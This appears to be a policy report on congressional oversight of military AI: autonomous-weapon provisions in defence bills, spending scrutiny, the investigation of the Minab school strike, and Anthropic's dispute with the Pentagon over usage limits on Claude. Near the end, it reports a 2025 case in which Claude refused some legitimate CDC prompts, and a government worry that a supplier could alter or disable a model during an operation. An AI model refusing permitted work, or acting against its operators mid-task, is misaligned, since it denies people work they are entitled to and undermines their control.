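Section 1524 of the House bill would close the gap that leaves Maven mostly outside the Directive. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* lists operational planning, target development, weapon selection and recommendations to attack among the functions the section covers. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. But the section would leave the Pentagon to write the rules. It names subjects the new policy must cover, such as testing, human intervention and traceability, but sets no standard for any of them, so the department could comply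 by writing a paragraph on each.

Section 1089 asks for less still. The new doctrine must provide for compliance with "safety and legal requirements", which already apply.

The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a House print dated 8 December 2026, combines the defence provisions with laws on the State Department, intelligence, water projects and forests. Sections that relate to the testing and use of autonomous weapons include one on deputy directors for the operational test office and the availability of its annual reports, one on an alternative testing route for selected programmes, and one on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones.

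The print had no bill number yet, and a compromise of this kind needs a vote in both chambers and the president's signature. Negotiators may have changed or dropped any of the committees' provisions on human responsibility, so the committee drafts show what each side wanted but are not a reliable guide to what the law will require. Packing so much into one bill also limits ordinary members' influence. A representative who votes against the bill because its limits on autonomous weapons are too weak must also vote against its provisions on military pay and forest management.

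### How spending escapes scrutiny

Legislators can refuse to pay for a weapon only if they know which part of the budget pays for it. The 2027 request for the Pentagon's appropriations bill came to $1.07 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A $500 million drone programme would be about 0.05% of that. Committee staff depend on the department to list such a programme on its own line, with a quantity and a price.

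The Pentagon's Replicator programme started without a budget line of its own, and in its first months members of Congress complained that they had heard little about what it would buy or how the department would pay for it. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced the programme in August 2023 and promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. It received about $500 million for 2024, some of it moved from other programmes, and the Pentagon asked for about $500 million more for 2025. The department named some of the drones it was buying, such as the Switchblade 600, which explodes on its target, but kept others secret.

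Without stated quantities and prices, $1 billion could buy 10,000 drones at $100,000 each or 1,000 at $1 million each. A legislator couldn't tell which the programme had promised, or whether it was failing. By the August 2025 deadline, the press reported deliveries in the hundreds.

An enemy could use a full list to prepare to jam the drones. That risk is a reason to withhold the list from the public, but not from cleared committee staff.

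In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under the command that runs its special forces. This makes the money harder to follow from year to year, because a new office with a new name has no record of missed goals. House section 1089 would also have the group write doctrine, so the organisation that buys and promotes the weapons would advise commanders on how to use them. Congress could ask the group to report, for each system, how many it ordered, how many arrived, what each cost and whether the system can select its own targets. The last item matters most for oversight and would take little work to report.

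Some defence spending bypasses the usual yearly review. In 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon about $150 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by simple majority. The appropriations committees, which normally review defence spending line by line, did not write that law, and the Pentagon has several years to spend the money. The Senate appropriators now argue that one-time funding can't replace steady yearly funding. They are mainly concerned about planning, but yearly funding also gives legislators a regular opportunity to refuse money.

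The type of contract also affects oversight. The Pentagon buys much of its new technology through "other transactions", agreements exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules. It typically describes a problem, chooses a company to build a prototype and, if the prototype works, can order large numbers without holding another competition. This attracts start-ups put off by the paperwork of an ordinary defence contract, and it can save a year or more. But the standard clauses on the government's rights to technical data don't apply automatically, so officials have to negotiate the right to inspect a model's training data.

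The two bills from Coons, Reed and Schiff partly address this by requiring tests "regardless of the acquisition pathway". Under either bill, a cheap drone bought through a fast purchasing agreement would need the same kind of realistic testing as a fighter aircraft's missile. Neither bill requires the contract to include a right of inspection.

Classified accounts are the hardest to check. The public budget shows some secret programmes only as code names or lump sums, and cleared members read the details in an annex. For the most secret programmes, the law lets the Secretary of Defense restrict reports to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, eight people in all. Those eight could try to cut the money, but they would have to persuade colleagues to vote for the cut without explaining it.

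Legislators don't always want to restrain this spending. The Senate draft that adds the human responsibility rules also authorises more than $1 billion extra for uncrewed naval systems, and its stated policy is to "maximize uses" of autonomy. Members with drone manufacturers in their districts have a reason to approve a vague budget line, and that incentive can hinder scrutiny more than Pentagon secrecy does.

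### Do statutes age too fast?

Opponents of detailed legislation argue, much as Senator Rounds did about the Directive, that software changes too fast for Congress to keep up. If a statute required a particular test for image recognition, the test might become useless once weapons relied on a different kind of model, but the Pentagon would still have to run it.

Slotkin's office replies in a summary of her bill that law must "anticipate future trends" as well as keep up with technology, and that some military decisions are too consequential for machines however good AI becomes. This argument holds for her ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, which depends on who decides and would apply equally to next year's software. It is weaker for rules about error rates and test conditions, which do change. The Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon has hardly changed since 2012, so a well-chosen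 legal category can last through many generations of software.

Congress also passes a new defense authorization act every year, so it can correct an outdated rule sooner than the objection suggests. It can also legislate a process for setting policy. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the 2026 act requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials to develop policy on advanced AI. This makes the policy easier to update, but it also means that its safeguards can change without a vote in Congress.

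The second objection is that fixed rules will slow weapons that soldiers need. The delay would depend on how the rules treat updates. For example, a drone updated every six months would have six versions in three years. Coons and Reed would treat a "substantially similar" version as already approved, and each approval lasts three years, so the drone might be reviewed once before development and once before fielding. Kelly would require a new test after every significant update, up to six in all. Schiff would require new reviews before development and before fielding whenever the algorithms or targets changed materially, for a total of 12 reviews if every version included such a change.

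Twelve senior reviews of one drone would take a lot of three officials' time, and Kelly's tests would fall to an office that Hegseth has cut to 46 staff. If Congress wants either system to work, it has to pay for the testers. Otherwise the office will either delay weapons or approve them without careful scrutiny.

The sponsors have tried to limit the delay in advance. Kelly's bill protects the development of supervised weapons that intercept incoming threats. Schiff's also exempts many defensive systems, but it would still require a review if a gun's field of fire covered a densely populated area, where a mistake would kill the most people. Slotkin's bill opens with the statement that the United States must "aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces. She has described the limits she wants as "reasonable and not overly dictatorial", according to Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy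 magazine.

The Coons and Reed bill makes a larger concession. In a real conflict, or for a "compelling national interest", the Under Secretary could "temporarily" waive the updated legal review "for longer than one year". The phrase sets no maximum, so drone software could change several times before a lawyer reviewed it again.

Schiff's bill sets conflicting requirements for weapons already in use. The Secretary must "immediately cease all use" of any weapon he can't certify as compliant, but must also send Congress a justification, "if any", for continuing to use it while engineers fix it. A Pentagon lawyer would probably read the second requirement as permission to keep using the weapon.

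Two of the bills also hold weapons to earlier versions of Pentagon policy. Schiff's bill uses the AI ethics principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, and Slotkin's uses the Directive of January 2023. This stops officials from quietly weakening the rules, a reasonable worry now that the White House has ordered a revision aimed partly at faster deployment. But if that revision also added a useful rule, such as a minimum review time for targets that software proposes, Slotkin's bill would still refer to the 2023 version, which lacks it.

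## Investigating harm after a strike

Even a weapon that has passed every test can kill the wrong people. Until investigators find out who died and why, legislators can't tell whether the fault lay in the rules, the software or the people using the weapon.

### From allegation to finding

A US civilian harm assessment usually follows these steps:

1. Someone reports harm. It may be a drone crew, a relative, a journalist or a monitoring group such as Airwars.
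2. Staff compare the date and place with the log of US strikes. If nothing matches, they normally close the case.
3. If a strike matches, they examine video, satellite images and intelligence from before and after it, and sometimes interview witnesses.
4. They decide whether the strike more likely than not harmed civilians.
5. A commander may acknowledge the harm, send condolences or offer money, and can order a separate investigation into who was at fault.
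6. Staff pass on the lessons, for example by correcting a map or changing a procedure.

The payments are voluntary and are not an admission of legal fault. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for them. Since US courts usually dismiss lawsuits over strikes, relatives are unlikely to get money any other way.

An investigation can fail at the first step, when someone tries to report harm. After US forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to the responsible command and learned that the command had no means of handling such reports, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

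Even when a claim succeeds, the family may learn very little about the strike. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, died in February 2024 when a US strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. The US military accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence, but Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026) reports that the letter did not describe the circumstances. His brother said the military paid the family nothing.

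### Records of AI-assisted decisions

The strike that killed al-Rawi was part of an attack on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month, the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find the targets. When Airwars asked two years later whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", but added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had meant. If the military cannot know this, the lack of any indication is weak evidence that AI was not used.

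Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they deal with whether civilians were harmed, not with the technology that helped to choose the target. To investigate the technology, an assessor would need at least these records:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Which images and reports the software used, and how old they were |
| Model version and settings | Which software engineers must rerun to repeat the result |
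| Recommendation | Whether the software proposed the target or a person added it |
| Confidence score | Whether the software rated the case as doubtful |
| Warnings | Which alerts appeared, and who dismissed them |
| Reviewer's action | Who approved, changed or rejected the target, and on what other evidence |
| Time taken | How long the reviewer had the file open |

Each record also needs the number of the strike it belongs to. The spokesperson's answer suggests that in 2024 nobody had linked the software's output to individual strikes, or that nobody looked for the link. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Project Maven, has since created a standard label for AI-produced intelligence. If that label stayed on the target file, an assessor could at least tell whether AI had contributed.

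Storage is not much of an obstacle to keeping records of strikes. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war. At a gigabyte of images and text per target, the records would take up 13 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Long drone videos would need more space.

### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Staff had heard that war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children. According to Airwars (2026), the first missile struck between about 11:16 and 11:20. One surviving teacher said the second came less than a minute later, though a Red Crescent doctor described staff moving pupils to the prayer room between the two strikes. Nasim Neyestani, a second-grade teacher, had started calling parents herself.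 They collected 14 of her 22 pupils in time, and she died in the prayer room with the other eight.

Reports of the death toll vary:

| Who reported it | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian authorities, to The New York Times in March | At least 175 | Not stated |
| Minab County's prosecutor, in April | 156 | 120 pupils, and a foetus counted separately |
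| Airwars, in October | At least 157 | 123 |

The last two figures are the most reliable. The prosecutor lowered an earlier official total of 168, even though Iran's government had an obvious interest in reporting a high number. Airwars built its own list of named victims, using local news reports and relatives' accounts to match siblings and parents. None of the children it identified was older than 13.

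The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Weapons specialists identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that neither Iran nor Israel is known to have. An official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary US assessment also found the United States at fault.

The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show separate entrances added by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. Central Command nevertheless created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026).

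At least one American intelligence analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool in 2019, but nobody had connected the tool to the military's official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late.

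Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence and approved the strikes anyway. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets. Commanders can also request target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone did so before the first day's strikes.

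These accounts come from anonymous officials and could be wrong in some details. But they agree closely, and the satellite images confirm the most important point, that the building had looked like a school for years.

### What officials have released

The Pentagon has published no findings about the strike on the school in Minab. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. But President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA.

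An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings to the command in April. On 19 May the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a House committee that the investigation was nearly finished. He said his staff had spent a weekend checking 39 reported incidents and that only the one in Minab "correlated with a US strike". He also appeared to call the school "an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guards] base".

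After a notable strike, the military's battle damage assessment normally has three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target, and analysts finished them within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts go through all the relevant intelligence. Cohen reported that nobody had ordered this stage as of early July. A US official replied that the outside investigation was meant to replace it, and that the delay since April came from mistakes going back years.

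One of Cohen's sources said the two inquiries could have run at the same time, and suggested another motive. In 2025 the agency's third-stage review of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims of success, and the agency's director later lost his job. This motive is hard to verify, but a second inquiry would have given Congress something to compare with the first.

Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the findings. In March more than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes and asked whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a war crime, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). About two dozen Democratic senators wrote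 a letter asking for an unclassified account of what went wrong and how the department would prevent it from happening again. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the next defense authorization act would limit Hegseth's travel money until he releases the Minab investigation and two others on Yemen.

Trump told Fox News in July that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. The findings still don't appear to be public, so people voted for a new Congress without an official account of the war's deadliest known strike on civilians.

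### Whether AI was at fault

Many people blamed AI as soon as they heard about the strike. Gizmodo reported that anonymous officials told The New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more likely. Semafor's sources also blamed people.

In September, officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. Bloomberg's findings are cited in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, though the headline goes further than the evidence cited. Staff had used Maven to build and check target lists in minutes, work that once took hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

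Relying too much on software is different from the software making an error. Maven would have made an identification error if it had labelled a picture of a playground as a barracks, but no public evidence shows that it did. The reports instead describe people who trusted Maven to catch a mistake that other people had left in a database. Maven did not flag the mistake, but whether that was a fault depends on what the contract required and what the operators had learned in training, and neither is public.

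Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was to blame. After the strike, it added a feature to Maven that re-examines intelligence for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The new feature shows that such a check was possible, but it doesn't prove the earlier version was defective, since companies often add safeguards after an accident.

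The public also doesn't know how the school got onto the first day's list. Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets that day, according to The Decoder. The school might have been one of them, or planners might have taken it from an older list. If the military kept the software's recommendation and the reviewer's log, those records would probably settle the question quickly.

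### The 2021 Kabul strike

Journalists have forced the Pentagon to correct its account of a strike before. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile. The Pentagon said the strike had stopped an Islamic State bomber, and General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called it "righteous".

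The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. He died with nine relatives, seven of them children. Reporters from The New York Times interviewed his colleagues and obtained security-camera footage of him loading containers of water, which the crew had apparently taken for explosives. The newspaper published its findings on 10 September, and The Washington Post published its own doubts the same day. A week later the Pentagon admitted that the strike was a mistake.

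The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence to fit an existing belief, but found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Records that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit later showed that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes, while officials were still defending the strike in public.

Reporters could visit Ahmadi's home and office in Kabul, but few foreign journalists could reach Minab during the war. The press still established within two weeks, using satellite images, videos and missile fragments, that an American missile had probably hit the school. The official admission came 19 days after the Kabul strike, but there has been none in the nine months since the Minab strike. Journalists can often show what a missile hit, but they need officials or leaked files to learn which warnings a commander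 saw.

The Kabul strike also shows that more time does not guarantee a better decision. The crew had eight hours rather than a few minutes, and used them to collect evidence for a mistaken belief. No one has suggested that software chose Ahmadi's car, but reviewers of an AI-assisted strike could make the same mistake. A full record of such a strike should therefore include the evidence they rejected as well as the evidence they accepted.

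### Casualty reports and staff cuts

The United States has changed its rules on reporting civilian deaths several times in ten years. In July 2016 President Obama ordered the government to publish yearly counts of its strikes outside war zones such as Iraq and Afghanistan and estimates of the fighters and civilians killed. The order covered the CIA as well as the military. In its first release, the government reported 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 and between 64 and 116 civilian deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, had estimated between 380 and 801. Because the government gave only totals, outsiders could not tell which strikes accounted for the difference.

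In March 2019 President Trump revoked the part of the order that required the yearly count. The rest remained, including instructions to investigate harm and offer condolences. His administration called the count superfluous because Congress already required the Pentagon to report each year on civilian casualties from its operations. The Pentagon's report was more detailed, since it had to list individual operations with dates and places, but it did not cover the CIA. The change therefore ended the public count of deaths from the most secret drone strikes.

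After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon tried to improve its investigations. Its 2022 action plan called for specialist staff at the regional commands, a common database and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon was moving towards carrying out the plan until Trump officials stalled it in 2025.

The center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited by The Intercept. The department abandoned the database, and Central Command kept only one specialist. Officials said the center's remaining nine staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab. According to Bloomberg's investigation, no civilian harm specialist had reviewed the school before the strike either.

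In May the Pentagon's inspector general described much of the civilian protection work as inactive. Wes Bryant, who led harm assessments at the center until the department forced him out, told The Intercept (2026) that the report was "completely whitewashed" because it left out a deliberate attempt to close the program. One serving official said that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed center.

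The center has also built an AI assistant that summarises where civilians live and work near an operation. In an Army exercise, it cut the time needed for these assessments by 97%. A defence official said a related tool in Maven gave civilians better protection. Such tools might help planners avoid hitting a school, but someone still has to investigate when a missile hits one, and the Pentagon has reported no similar gain in investigations.

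### Whether later scrutiny can replace earlier checks

Investigating afterwards works best when mistakes are rare and visible. Speaking about the Iran war, Cooper told Congress in May that he knew of "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions". Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of alleged civilian harm in Iran. Some may turn out to be Israeli strikes or false reports, but someone has to check. At two working days each, 300 allegations would take one person about two and a half years to assess, or a team of ten about 12 weeks.

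The first formal findings on Minab reached Central Command in April, when US forces had already struck most or all of the 13,000 targets they hit in the war's first 38 days. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had provisionally traced the mistake to outdated data by 11 March, the war's 12th day. At 300 targets a day, the low end of the later pace, US forces would strike another 7,800 by day 38. If 0.5% of those targets were based on outdated data like the school's, 39 places were still in danger.

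An early warning to planners would have come too late for Minab, but it could have saved lives elsewhere. Commanders may have searched the list of remaining targets for old records, but no public account describes such a search. Sources told Cohen that Central Command had restricted what investigators learned in interviews to a handful of officers, while other commanders were still launching strikes. Investigators sometimes need to keep testimony confidential so that witnesses don't copy one another, but they could still have told every planner to recheck buildings whose images were several years old.

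Checking the targets before the war would have taken less work. Spending five minutes comparing each of the first day's 1,000 targets with a recent satellite image would take about 83 hours, or one shift for 11 people. The reviewers would still misidentify some disguised sites, but probably not a building with a playground and painted walls.

A busy commander can ignore the checks that come before a strike. The alerts about old intelligence apparently worked as designed, and officers bypassed them. A commander who expects investigators to find the dismissed alert within weeks has more reason to stop and read it. Later scrutiny can therefore strengthen an earlier check, but it can't replace one, because it starts only after someone has died and, in Iran, after thousands more strikes.

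Lessons from one war can also improve the checks before the next. Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in the 52-day US campaign in Yemen in 2025. The center contributed to a classified study of that campaign, but an official told The Intercept that it was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the strikes themselves. The Pentagon therefore missed a chance, a year before Minab, to learn whether old target files were causing deaths. The register of AI incidents in the pending House defence bill might help, but only if investigators identify incidents to record.

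### Questions for Congress

The new Congress will have to ask for much of this information. In November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for Pentagon officials on how the department uses AI for targeting and what protects civilians from harm. Minab shows why legislators should raise the two subjects together. An official responsible for Maven can say the data came from elsewhere, and an official responsible for the data can say planners should have checked it.

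Vague questions invite the answer Congress has already heard many times, that the matter is under investigation. The public evidence on Minab leaves several gaps that officials could fill with a number, a name or a document:

- Did Maven propose the school as a target, or did planners take it from an existing list?
- Who dismissed the warnings about old intelligence, and how many other targets had the same warning?
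- How many of the first day's targets went through the optional vetting?
- Which of the software's inputs, recommendations and review times has the military kept?
- After the preliminary findings in March, did anyone recheck the targets that remained?
- How many people now assess reports of civilian harm, and how many reports are waiting?

Officials may need a closed session to answer questions about individual targets. They could say in public how many people investigate civilian deaths, because that number would not help an enemy hide a missile launcher.

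## When AI companies set conditions on military use

Private companies built the software that Congress wants to ask about, and they have some say over how the military uses it. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes. The dispute that followed is the clearest test so far of whether a supplier can and should limit how an elected government fights.

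### How a supplier can limit its model

A company can train a model to refuse some requests, monitor how customers use it, forbid certain uses by contract, or decline to sell. These methods differ in how well they work once the model runs on a classified network.

| Method | What it does | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model refuse or avoid certain tasks | Still works, because it is part of the model |
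| Monitoring software | Detects certain requests and sometimes blocks them | Works only as far as the customer allows, and the company may not see the results |
| Usage policy | Forbids certain uses by contract | Binds the customer, but the company may never learn of a breach |
| Refusal to sell | Denies the customer the model or its next version | Doesn't recall a copy already delivered |

Anthropic's usage policy was a promise by the military that the company had no technical means of enforcing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government version of Claude carries software that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't block anything. The company also can't read the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model it has delivered. To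 alter Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

Conditions trained into a model are easier to enforce but less precise. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that it meant to obstruct the agency. But in a war, even an accidental refusal could be dangerous.

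In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the Minab school strike. He added that such use would not have broken Anthropic's rules. The company had objected to weapons that choose targets without a person involved, and at Minab people had approved the target.

### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

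American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts worth up to the same amount. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military work banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

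In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", which officials also worded as "all lawful purposes" and "any lawful use". In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy required such a term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

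In explaining Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare, Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The Congressional Research Service notes that he also said publicly that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". This objection could therefore lapse as models improve. Anthropic defended its ban on surveillance differently, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its case was not purely technical, since it also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

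The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude, or any comparable model, in an autonomous weapon. Its dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude, was over whether the military would be allowed to use the model that way in the future.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He still gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the country needs. A government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but it would be odd to force a company it suspects of sabotage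 to keep supplying software.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Claude was still running inside Maven when the bombing of Iran began the following morning.

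### OpenAI's agreement and the meaning of "lawful"

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It published parts of the contract, which allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes but barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep its own safety software running and involve engineers with security clearances. It also said the contract referred to the relevant laws and policies as they stood, so later changes would not loosen its terms. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

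If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can see more than Anthropic could. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business, called the promised safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to staff that the press obtained.

The clause on weapons forbids less than it seems to, since a drone that passed its reviews could satisfy it while choosing its own targets. This is possible because the Directive lets commanders exercise their judgment before launch. The cloud restriction may matter more in practice, because a drone whose radio link fails can't reach a model in a distant data centre.

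The table compares a bare "all lawful purposes" term with the two limits Anthropic wanted to keep.

| Use of the model | "All lawful purposes" | With Anthropic's two limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend targets for a person to approve | Allowed | Allowed |
| Help with an offensive cyber operation | Allowed if the operation is lawful | Allowed if the operation is lawful |
| Control a drone that chooses which lorry to attack | Allowed after the required tests and reviews | Forbidden |
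| Combine purchased records to track millions of Americans | Allowed unless a law forbids it | Forbidden |
| Deliberately attack civilians | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The term is only as strict as the law behind it, and the law places few limits on the third and fourth uses. The law of war sets no maximum error rate for software, and the Pentagon can rewrite the Directive or waive the senior review it requires. In April the Congressional Research Service wrote that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on the models' reliability. US agencies can also buy records of people's movements from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to turn millions of these records into individual profiles.

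Much also depends on who decides what is lawful, which is usually the Pentagon's own lawyers, often in secret. A supplier might think, as Britain reportedly did, that the strikes on suspected drug boats were illegal. It could protest, but it would be arguing with its customer over the meaning of a contract, and it might not know that its model had been involved.

If a contract allows "all lawful purposes" with no other conditions, the military can use the model in more ways whenever the Pentagon loosens a policy, without anyone renegotiating the contract. But if every contract has the same term, one statute setting a minimum standard would restrict every supplier's model at once, which no company's usage policy can do.

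### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two laws against it. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
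| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: left the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon excluded it for refusing a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A chance afterwards was enough |

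In California, Judge Rita Lin found the evidence of a security threat weak. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. It was dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that the company might tamper with a future version. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a new contract.

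The appeals court majority thought future versions of Anthropic's models posed enough risk, because Anthropic shapes each new model through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. The majority held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law.

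Lin and the majority largely described the same facts. Anthropic has no off switch, but it decides how the next model will behave. Testing before deployment is the obvious protection, and Lin noted that the government never explained in its record why this would be insufficient. Testing would not catch every rare refusal, but that is true of any supplier's model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI.

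The California case also showed that the Pentagon had failed to notify Congress properly. Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees which less drastic measures it considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed none of these measures. The committees heard about the decision promptly but lacked the information they needed to judge it, and Lin found no sign that they had asked for more.

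Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its challenge, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

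### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon began removing Anthropic's products before the courts had finished. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove them within 180 days, by 2 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Later that month the department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

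Maven now uses OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Neither remark shows which model makes fewer mistakes about targets, so a legislator could reasonably ask whether anyone compared the models' error rates before the switch.

### Who should set the terms

Hegseth argued on democratic grounds that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, developed this argument in its response to Lin's ruling. AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

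This argument applies whether or not Anthropic's two limits were wise. A company with large sales in China might forbid the use of its model in a war over Taiwan, and American voters couldn't remove its directors. If every supplier set its own limits, commanders would also have to remember which model they could use for which task.

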